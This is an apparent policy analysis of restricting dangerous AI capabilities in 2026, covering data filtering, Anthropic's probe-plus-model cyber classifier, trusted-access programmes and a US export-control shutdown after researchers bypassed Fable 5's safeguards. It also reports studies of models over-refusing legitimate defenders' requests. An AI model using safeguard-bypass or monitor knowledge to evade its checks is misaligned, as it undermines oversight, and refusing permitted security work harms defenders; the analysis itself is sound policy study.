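These results suggest the hypothesis that removal works better for separable facts than for skills that a model assembles from general reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why filtering kept out hazardous biology, while other researchers who filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. They guess that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so filtering out those documents keeps it out of the model. Rudeness requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from text almost anywhere in its training data.

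Exploit writing falls between the two, since it combines specialised facts with ordinary programming. Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for security tasks, yet it became much better at exploits than its predecessor, which fits this warning.

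The first half of the hypothesis, that removal works for separable facts, has good support. Three research groups using different methods kept knowledge of biology or medicine out of small models, and a little retraining did not close the gap in their knowledge. The effect grew stronger with model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters in one study and 5 billion in another. The main doubt is whether it holds for much larger models, which Rathi and Radford caution might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

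The second half is much weaker, and one result seems to contradict it. In Jin and colleagues' table, the removal of cybersecurity held up better than the removal of biology under both methods and in all three models. The most likely reason is that the cybersecurity questions are also multiple-choice, so they test whether a model knows facts about attacks. Those facts may be easier to separate from the rest of its knowledge than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology. If so, the result supports the hypothesis about facts and is not evidence about skills. The original models also knew less cybersecurity, so there was less to come back.

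Jin and colleagues' results contain one small hint of entanglement between cybersecurity and mathematics. Removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4 cut its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4 to 53.6 percent, while removing biology cut it only to 66.0. But the score mostly recovered with further training, and the other two models lost about the same few points whichever subject was removed.

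A proper test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data included security material, and then have both try to find and exploit flaws in real software. If the filtered model programmed just as well but wrote far fewer exploits, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Anthropic may have run a similar test for Opus 4.7, but others could learn from it only if Anthropic published the comparison.

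Even where removal works, its value depends on how hard the missing facts are to find. Separable facts are the easiest to keep out of a model, but also the easiest to supply later in a document or search result. Filtering is therefore most useful for scarce or scattered knowledge, and least useful for anything in a standard textbook.

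## Can requests or users be sorted when the skill is the same?

A developer that cannot keep a harmful skill out of a model can instead control which requests the model answers, and for whom. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released one set of weights under two names. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards on computer security and biology, while Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of vetted partners and lacked some of those safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in the same way.

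### How a safeguard classifier works

Anthropic's safeguard classifier for computer security, which screens exchanges with the model, has two stages.

1. A probe, which is a small detector, reads the activity inside the model as it processes each exchange. It screens all traffic.
2. When the probe flags an exchange, a second language model examines it. The system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block.

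Having the larger model examine only a small part of the traffic presumably saves money. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its own automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out in many steps, because these can enable widespread abuse.

When the classifier blocked a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's own apps, the app passed the request to Opus 4.8 and told the user. API customers got a refusal with a reason, unless they had arranged for Opus to answer instead.

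Anthropic sorted security work into four categories to decide what the classifier should block. The table shows how Anthropic intended to treat each category on Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
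| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The prohibited activities help attackers far more than defenders, although Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them. High-risk activities are part of a penetration tester's daily work, and Anthropic writes that their legitimacy depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Because you can rarely tell either from the text of a request, even a classifier that categorized every request correctly would block a hospital's penetration tester along with a criminal.

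Whether finding a flaw is high-risk or low-risk depends on what other models can do, which makes this a version of the foreign-availability test for control lists. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed it then, before any other tool could, would have greatly helped an attacker, but the same answer today would add nothing because every scanner detects the flaw.

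Classifiers miss some harmful requests and flag some harmless ones, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It chose to release the model sooner and accept more false alarms rather than wait until the classifiers were more precise.

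### The cost to harmless work

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, a figure that includes sessions for everyday tasks such as writing letters. CovertSwarm, a security-testing firm, objected in its commentary *Claude Fable 5* that for anyone running security work "that 5% is the job".

Technical work set off the classifiers much more often. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects results from independent testers. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable results, the figure was about 35 percent. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 scored 93 percent on a test of graduate-level science if Opus answered the blocked questions, and 56 percent if every refusal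 counted as a failure. The overall Vals index only fell from 75.1 to 74.9, so almost all of the loss was in a few subjects.

Anthropic also compared several models on FrontierBench, which consists of 74 hard tasks that a model carries out from a command line.

| Model | Calls flagged | Attempts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

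These are ordinary benchmark tasks, so presumably nearly all the flags were on harmless work. The tasks lean more towards science and engineering than most users' work does, and they include computational biology, so some of the flags may have come from the biology classifier. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model can do this work without interruption, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards would have caught as much misuse.

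Fable 5's biology safeguards were stricter still, blocking almost all biology questions at launch (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and in August reported about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks. Users could now ask about symptoms or laboratory results. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model, so Fable 5 could not be used for professional drug development.

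The remaining difficulty was judging purpose, because beneficial work can also involve pathogens and toxins. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

Published improvements in safeguards need careful reading. In *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026), Anthropic told users of its coding tool to expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the security safeguards than on Fable 5. Part of that reduction came from Anthropic's policy decision to let the new model look for vulnerabilities. The company's false-alarm figures also leave out many harmless users, because a classifier that blocks an honest penetration tester is working as Anthropic intended, and the block doesn't count as a mistake.

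### Defenders who sound like attackers

Developers also train models to refuse requests that look harmful, without a separate classifier. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects defenders, using 2,390 requests, all legitimate, from an American competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The researchers counted outright refusals, deflections and answers too vague to be useful from three models released in 2024.

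| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| Stating that the user had authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| Containing both the words and the statement | 50.0% |

The models refused most often on some of the most important work. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, and none about analysing logs.

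Individual words only partly explained the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict refusals and scored them by how often they rated a refused request as more likely to be refused than an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. A program that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827, while one that used only the suspicious words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, as a defender's questions about an attack inevitably do.

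The comparison of wordings is weaker than it looks because the groups with and without attack vocabulary contain different requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning, but the requests that mention exploits may have asked for riskier help. A further test on the same tasks still suggests that claims of authorisation themselves caused some refusals. The three models are also old now, and newer ones may handle such requests better.

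Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to trick them. That association could be reasonable if liars make such claims more often than honest users do, but it leaves honest defenders with nothing they can write to persuade the model. The problem is worse for an unsupervised AI agent than for a person, because the agent may leave a repair unfinished without reporting it.

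### Source code and compiled programs

Anthropic set different limits for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The model may look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in binaries, the compiled instructions that a computer runs. Anthropic also still blocks penetration testing and exploit development. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that the company expected about 85 percent fewer interventions than on Fable 5.

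Distinguishing source code from binaries makes sense for commercial software. Companies usually sell the binary and keep the source code, so someone with the source code probably works for the maker and can fix the flaws the model finds. An outsider trying to break in usually has only the binary. The form of the code is also like a wavelength on a control list, because the classifier can check it without knowing who is asking.

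Having the source code is much weaker evidence of intent when the software is open-source, because anyone can read the code of Firefox, including people who want to attack its users. A hospital may want to examine the compiled software in a medical device whose maker has gone out of business, and Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for such work. OpenAI checks the user instead. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* describes a model that lets vetted defenders analyse compiled software.

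For open-source code, then, the case for Anthropic's line depends on defenders benefiting more than attackers. They do if they find flaws and repair them promptly, and an attacker who learns of a flaw from Opus 5 still has to write the exploit without its help. This argument is reasonable, though weaker for software that nobody maintains. Anthropic later applied the same line to Fable 5.1, but kept a wider safety margin because that model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

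### Few attackers among many users

Even an accurate filter on single requests produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare, as does monitoring users' histories. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a filter catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The filter would flag 950 malicious requests and 49,950 harmless ones.

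- It flags 950 malicious requests and misses 50.
- It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless requests.
- Of the 50,900 flagged requests, fewer than 2 percent are malicious.

For half of the flagged requests to be malicious, the filter could flag no more than about one in a thousand harmless requests. A second stage helps. If it cleared 90 percent of the harmless requests flagged by the first and kept 95 percent of the malicious ones, about 15 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes the two stages do not make the same mistakes, which is optimistic if the same kinds of request are hard for both to classify.

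How much the false alarms matter depends on what the provider does after a flag. Most of the 49,950 people lose little if a slightly weaker model answers them, but the same filter would be intolerable if the provider closed their accounts.

Information about users can help more than a better filter. If the provider could identify a group that sent 10,000 requests, 1,000 of them malicious, the original filter would flag 950 malicious requests and 450 harmless ones, so about 68 percent of its flags would be correct. The filter would be no more accurate than before, but it would have far fewer harmless requests to misjudge. Trusted access is meant to create a group with almost no attackers, where nearly every flag would be a mistake and the provider could loosen the filter.

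### Anthropic's programmes for security work

Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a list of organisations it had chosen. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that an expansion in June brought the total to about 200. The new members, which Anthropic declined to name, came from 15 countries and included power, healthcare and communications organisations.

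Users apply to join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes an earlier version with one level of access, which could lift the blocks on high-risk dual-use work but not on prohibited work. In October 2026 the company introduced three tiers, all of which included Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

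| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
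| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Review | Target of two days | Target of two weeks, often longer | No target; the US government takes part |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and describe the work. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or public credit for a recently reported flaw. A smaller firm needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A company's own testing team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Campbell's students could only type such evidence of authorisation into a chat.

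Even approved users, at every tier, are prohibited from extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Members may use their access only on their own organisation's systems or for independent research on flaws that they report. Security firms need separate approval to use it for client work, and so far they cannot get approval for products that let customers query the model themselves.

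Anthropic monitors members more closely in return. It normally requires them to let Anthropic keep their data, and people review some of the exchanges that automated systems flag. The standard retention period for Mythos models is 30 days. Some customers have exemptions, and Anthropic is introducing a system that runs the checks on records in the customer's own storage. Retention can put people off. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to evaluate Fable 5 because it did not want to hand over its private questions.

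### OpenAI and the biology programmes

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI began its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and then added tiers for people who gave more evidence that they were defenders. The current version has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

Blue reduces refusals on some general models for work such as malware analysis and secure code review. Red is for advanced security assessments and also gives access to specialised security models, though the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. Approved access takes effect only once an administrator enables it and someone turns it on for a request.

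OpenAI accepts individuals only for Blue. An approved individual gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards still apply on GPT-6 Astra and the 6.1 and 6.2 models. Anthropic offers individuals its strongest models, but only for defensive work.

Approval for security work does not give access to biology capabilities, which have separate programmes. By 2025 Anthropic was exempting some users from its biology classifiers after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate and kept information secure. It has since developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to give researchers a version of Mythos suited to professional research and development. OpenAI admits selected institutions with service agreements to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and considers their biosafety and security controls. A self-taught programmer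 may have no credential comparable to the controls a laboratory can usually show.

### Comparison with export licensing

Under the validated end-user authorisation in US export law, the government vets a foreign company once, and exporters can then send it specified items without a licence for each shipment. Anthropic's programme has the same main features: a named user, a stated purpose, security conditions and limits on passing on access.

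Anthropic's grounds for refusing an organisation also resemble those an export official would consider for a shipment of machine tools. The October version of its programme page lists the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel access to it. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

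A developer keeps the model on its own servers, so it can watch how a customer uses it and cut off access at once, which a government cannot do with a machine tool it has allowed to be exported. But the developer also sells the access it is deciding whether to grant, so it has a commercial reason to approve large customers and little reason to spend hours reviewing a small one.

### Who gets left out, and who decides

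Trusted access favours organisations that can document what they do. A volunteer who maintains an important open-source program, or a new firm with one certified tester, may be as honest and skilled as a bank's security team and still not qualify for offensive testing. Foreign defenders can also be excluded because of where they are based, as when Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations while it discussed wider access with the US government.

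Maintainers and independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, which covers checking whether a flaw is real, and anyone can use the company's general models to look for flaws in source code. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. These measures help with finding and repairing flaws, but they don't give a small foreign testing firm the same tools as a large American one.

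Because approved accounts are also worth stealing, both companies have made them harder for anyone but the owner to use. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members must use these passkeys from September 2026, and OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to comply. Anthropic requires members to replace access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December Defense Access will no longer accept long-lived keys. These measures do little to stop an approved employee from misusing the access. For that, Anthropic relies on retained records, limits on the number of users and, in the two higher tiers, background checks.

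The objection about company discretion is harder to answer. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It said in July that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. It then offered an appeal form, and the current terms let rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

A company can also restrict users without telling them. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against helping to build rival advanced models, and at first users could not see when it was applied. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's announcement reversing this, which called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff". The change came within days of the launch, which shows that criticism can work quickly, but users had no rule to appeal to.

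The developer has the usage records and can respond to an attack within minutes, which justifies giving it the power to suspend an account at once. This is a weaker reason to let it make the final decision to exclude an honest defender, since that decision could wait for an independent review.

### Open-weight models

Sorting requests and users doesn't restrict an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run and alter it without the provider. It therefore protects only the capabilities that closed models have and open ones lack. When Anthropic examined the software flaws at issue in a US government order on Fable 5 in June, it found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot. For those flaws, blocking Fable 5 would have inconvenienced defenders without keeping much from an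 attacker. The flaws were routine, so the comparison provides little evidence about the more difficult exploits that set Mythos 5 apart.

Under Anthropic's categories, finding a kind of flaw no longer counts as high-risk once widely available models can find it. The company then has less reason to block requests to find such flaws or to check who is asking.

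## What happened when the US put export controls on AI models in 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Researchers had reported a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, which was open to the public and had the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. No court ruled on whether they were legal, and the government never published its evidence.

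### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a much gentler approach, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to create a test for models with advanced hacking skills and a voluntary arrangement with the companies that build them. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had abruptly postponed an almost identical draft in late May.

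The test is a classified benchmark of a model's computer security capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models". This control is almost purely capability-based, since it measures the worrying skill directly rather than through a proxy such as training compute. But developers cannot see the threshold. The secrecy is partly justified because a company that knew the test could train its model to score just below the threshold. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* accepts that some technical details may need to stay classified, but argues that companies cannot plan around a standard they have never seen.

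Under the voluntary framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose which trusted partners would get it early. Officials could have the model for up to 30 days before those partners did, and the public would presumably wait longer.

The order also stated that nothing in this part authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Just Security pointed out that to impose such a requirement lawfully, the administration would have needed to rely on an existing statute, which the order did not do, or get a new one from Congress.

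### From the first letter to the last

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, and it reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The letter was an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that specified exports need a licence. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

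Anthropic shut off both models that evening and left its other models running. The company said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The UK AI Security Institute also lost access to the models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the controls in two further letters.

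| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign national | Licence needed for any foreign national |
| 26 June | No change | Exemption for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed, but Anthropic agreed to limit access to approved US organisations |

Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. The last letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, removed the licence requirement for both models. So after 30 June, a privately negotiated agreement, rather than a formal export control, kept Mythos 5 within approved American organisations.

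Anthropic accepted other conditions too. DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company made several promises. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic promised to proactively detect security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick's public explanation was less specific. Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that he wrote of two weeks' work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

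Anthropic said that when a new model substantially advances capabilities that matter to national security, it will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards and provide staff to help test them. It will also tell officials about significant ways around its safeguards and show them its threat reports before publication. The company promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

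### The legal grounds

The Commerce Department cited two sources of authority, which Mayer Brown sets out.

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- The military-intelligence rule in the export regulations lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

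Lawyers called the letter new because it treated the model itself as controlled technology. The cancelled 2025 rule had covered model weights, which someone could copy and carry abroad. Export law defines technology as something required for another item, and Commerce did not identify any item that required Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before models like Claude existed.

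Treating remote access as an export was a bigger step, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had long advised that ordinary remote use of software is not one. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Bureau also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a "release" of it, because access alone does not reveal the technology. A person who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but does not see the weights or source code.

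The essay predicts that Commerce will reply that foreign laboratories can use access to a model to copy its skills by distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. But the export rules already allow a similar risk. Sharing a program's compiled code with a foreign national inside the United States is not a deemed export, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The distillation argument also seems to apply much better to a laboratory sending millions of queries than to an ordinary subscriber. It could justify limits on suspicious bulk use, but hardly a licence requirement for every foreigner who uses a model for ordinary tasks.

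The military-intelligence rule fit the government's concern better than it fit the order's worldwide scope. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive capabilities gave Commerce a factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use them. But the rule covers particular countries and uses, while the order required licences regardless of the user's country or occupation. The firm found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on the rule.

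Anthropic might also have relied on the exemption for widely disseminated software, a defence the Harvard Law Review essay calls plausible. That argument would be hard to combine with the claim that customers never receive the model. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control in the US list's temporary category for new technologies. Every developer would then know which technical features concerned the government, though officials would first have to find features they could define.

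### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain the market position it would lose to competitors during a suspension.

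Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyers discussed the dismissal at the end of July, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Just Security had expected the courts to immediately block any permitting scheme that lacked plausible statutory backing. But the control ended before a judge could rule, so the government never had to defend its reading of the law and remains free to try it again.

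Congress could settle the question of remote access by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use a controlled American item over a network. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it then went to the Senate's banking committee. It was still pending on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown.

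Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought the government lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency arguably has. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, says more cautiously that the 2018 act does not "explicitly" address remote access.

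### A dangerous capability or ordinary defence?

The government made its case mostly through anonymous remarks and leaks. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort, which the government used only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. According to public reporting summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get past the model's safeguards and use its unrestricted hacking skills, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits.

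If that was true, the concern was serious, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using hacking capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. Officials could not have determined in one afternoon how far the reported technique reached. They could reasonably have preferred a few days' interruption to the risk that foreign spies would exploit it first.

Anthropic gave a much less alarming account. The report came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had already found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every other model it tested could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. The company concluded that the researchers had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that it blocked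 as a precaution. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council.

The disagreement was partly about what counted as a failure. Under Anthropic's own rules, Fable 5 was supposed to block exploit development, even for users with a good reason to ask. By that standard the safeguards had failed, and the government was right to take notice. Anthropic was also slow to acknowledge the exploit code publicly. On 12 June it mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws, and it did not mention the exploit code until its account of 30 June.

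But a safeguard can fail without giving an attacker anything useful. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, the Amazon researchers did not obtain a dangerous capability that was otherwise unavailable. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an interest in the result, though anyone with the Amazon report could repeat it. In their letter, the security leaders agree with Anthropic about what ordinary defenders do, which they are well placed to judge.

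The technique still got past the safeguards, and the comparison can't show whether it would have worked for harder tasks too. Anthropic says it exposed none of the skills that set Mythos 5 apart, and that thousands of hours of testing before launch, some of it with the US and British governments, had found no method that broadly defeated the safeguards. That makes Anthropic's account the more likely one. But outsiders have only the company's word about how far this technique went, and the government has published nothing to confirm or contradict it.

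How the dispute ended doesn't settle it either. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls. The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also interrupted more harmless programming and debugging. If Anthropic was right about the original behaviour, those interruptions came from blocking something customers could have got from a weaker model.

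Anthropic's broader objection was that no developer could meet the standard the government seemed to be applying. Every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so withdrawing a model whenever someone found one would stop nearly all releases. This is a persuasive argument against treating every bypass alike, but it does not show that a government should never act on one. Anthropic itself says that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set by statute.

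Such a process would need a way to grade bypasses. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon finding would score very low on the first question and, if Anthropic is right, on the second. The public evidence doesn't answer the other two. Companies that sell the models should not set the scale alone, but even a rough scale would have made it clearer in June what the two sides disagreed about.

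Another explanation is that the government's hostility to Anthropic influenced its decision. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the two were already in court. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But it argues that the feud and the secrecy leave little reason to give this administration the benefit of the doubt. There is no direct evidence of retaliation, but officials would have been much more credible if they had published a technical finding.

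### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI changed its plans within two weeks. It had intended to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that OpenAI said it did not want such limited access to become the "long-term default". RANE also warned that the new restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

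The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a developer that joined could still share its models with other foreign governments. The last point matters to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which need early access to test models before public release.

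Several analysts concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this on the day of OpenAI's limited release, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wrote in July of "a licensing system in disguise". Conner wrote both the October article and the one for the Center for American Progress, which is on the political left, so those two count as one opinion. Still, the agreement is striking because these analysts usually want very different things from government.

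The argument is that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Commerce showed that it could take a company's best product off the market in an evening. OpenAI then agreed to a request to limit its own release and waited for approval before going further. No known law required it to do so, but the June letter gave it a good reason to comply.

Strictly speaking, only Anthropic needed a licence, and only for 18 days. The evidence for a wider licensing system comes from two companies over one summer, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Even so, "de facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. In some ways the arrangement was worse for a developer than actual licensing, which normally comes with published rules and a formal decision.

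### Nationality, notice and substitutes

A June order restricting foreigners' access also cut off every American customer, because Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that assess users' nationality. Such controls would have let Americans keep their access, but nationality is a poor guide to danger. The order excluded British safety testers and would have admitted an American criminal. On 26 June the government partly stopped relying on nationality when it exempted trusted organisations and their foreign employees. Officials can vet organisations this way when a model has a few hundred customers, but not when it has hundreds of millions of users.

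The letter took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers and complied at once. An order to a developer that had already published its weights would have achieved very little, since the developer no longer controls the copies (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Undoing the order took much longer than imposing it, and Anthropic spent more than two weeks negotiating to get its models back.

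The lack of explanation for the order was harder to justify than its speed. Officials had a good reason not to tell the public how to get past the safeguards, but that reason didn't apply to Anthropic, which had to work out which report had prompted the order. The Atlantic Council proposes public criteria for restricting a model, a written finding of broad and continuing harm that would reach Congress within 48 hours, and a 30-day limit on emergency orders unless new evidence supports renewal. The time limit would not have affected the June controls, which ended sooner, but the written finding would have forced officials to say whether they were worried about a few minor flaws or about everything Mythos 5 could do.

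How much the order could have protected anyone also depends on that distinction. While Fable 5 was off, people could still find the flaws in the Amazon report with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or with Kimi K2.7, whose weights no US order could restrict. For the behaviour that prompted it, the order therefore kept almost nothing from attackers. It might have kept much more from them if the technique had unlocked the exploit skills in which Mythos 5 was well ahead of other models. Nobody has shown publicly that the technique did so, or that the shutdown prevented an attack, so June 2026 is a poor test of what such an order could do against a dangerous capability that other models lack.

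## When is restricting a general capability worth its cost?

Restricting a general capability is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it takes away. Both amounts depend on what people do when they lose access to a model. If attackers can easily switch to another model, the restriction protects nobody, as probably happened in June 2026 with the flaws in the Amazon report. Honest users lose little from a restriction if they can easily switch.

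### The misuse-use trade-off

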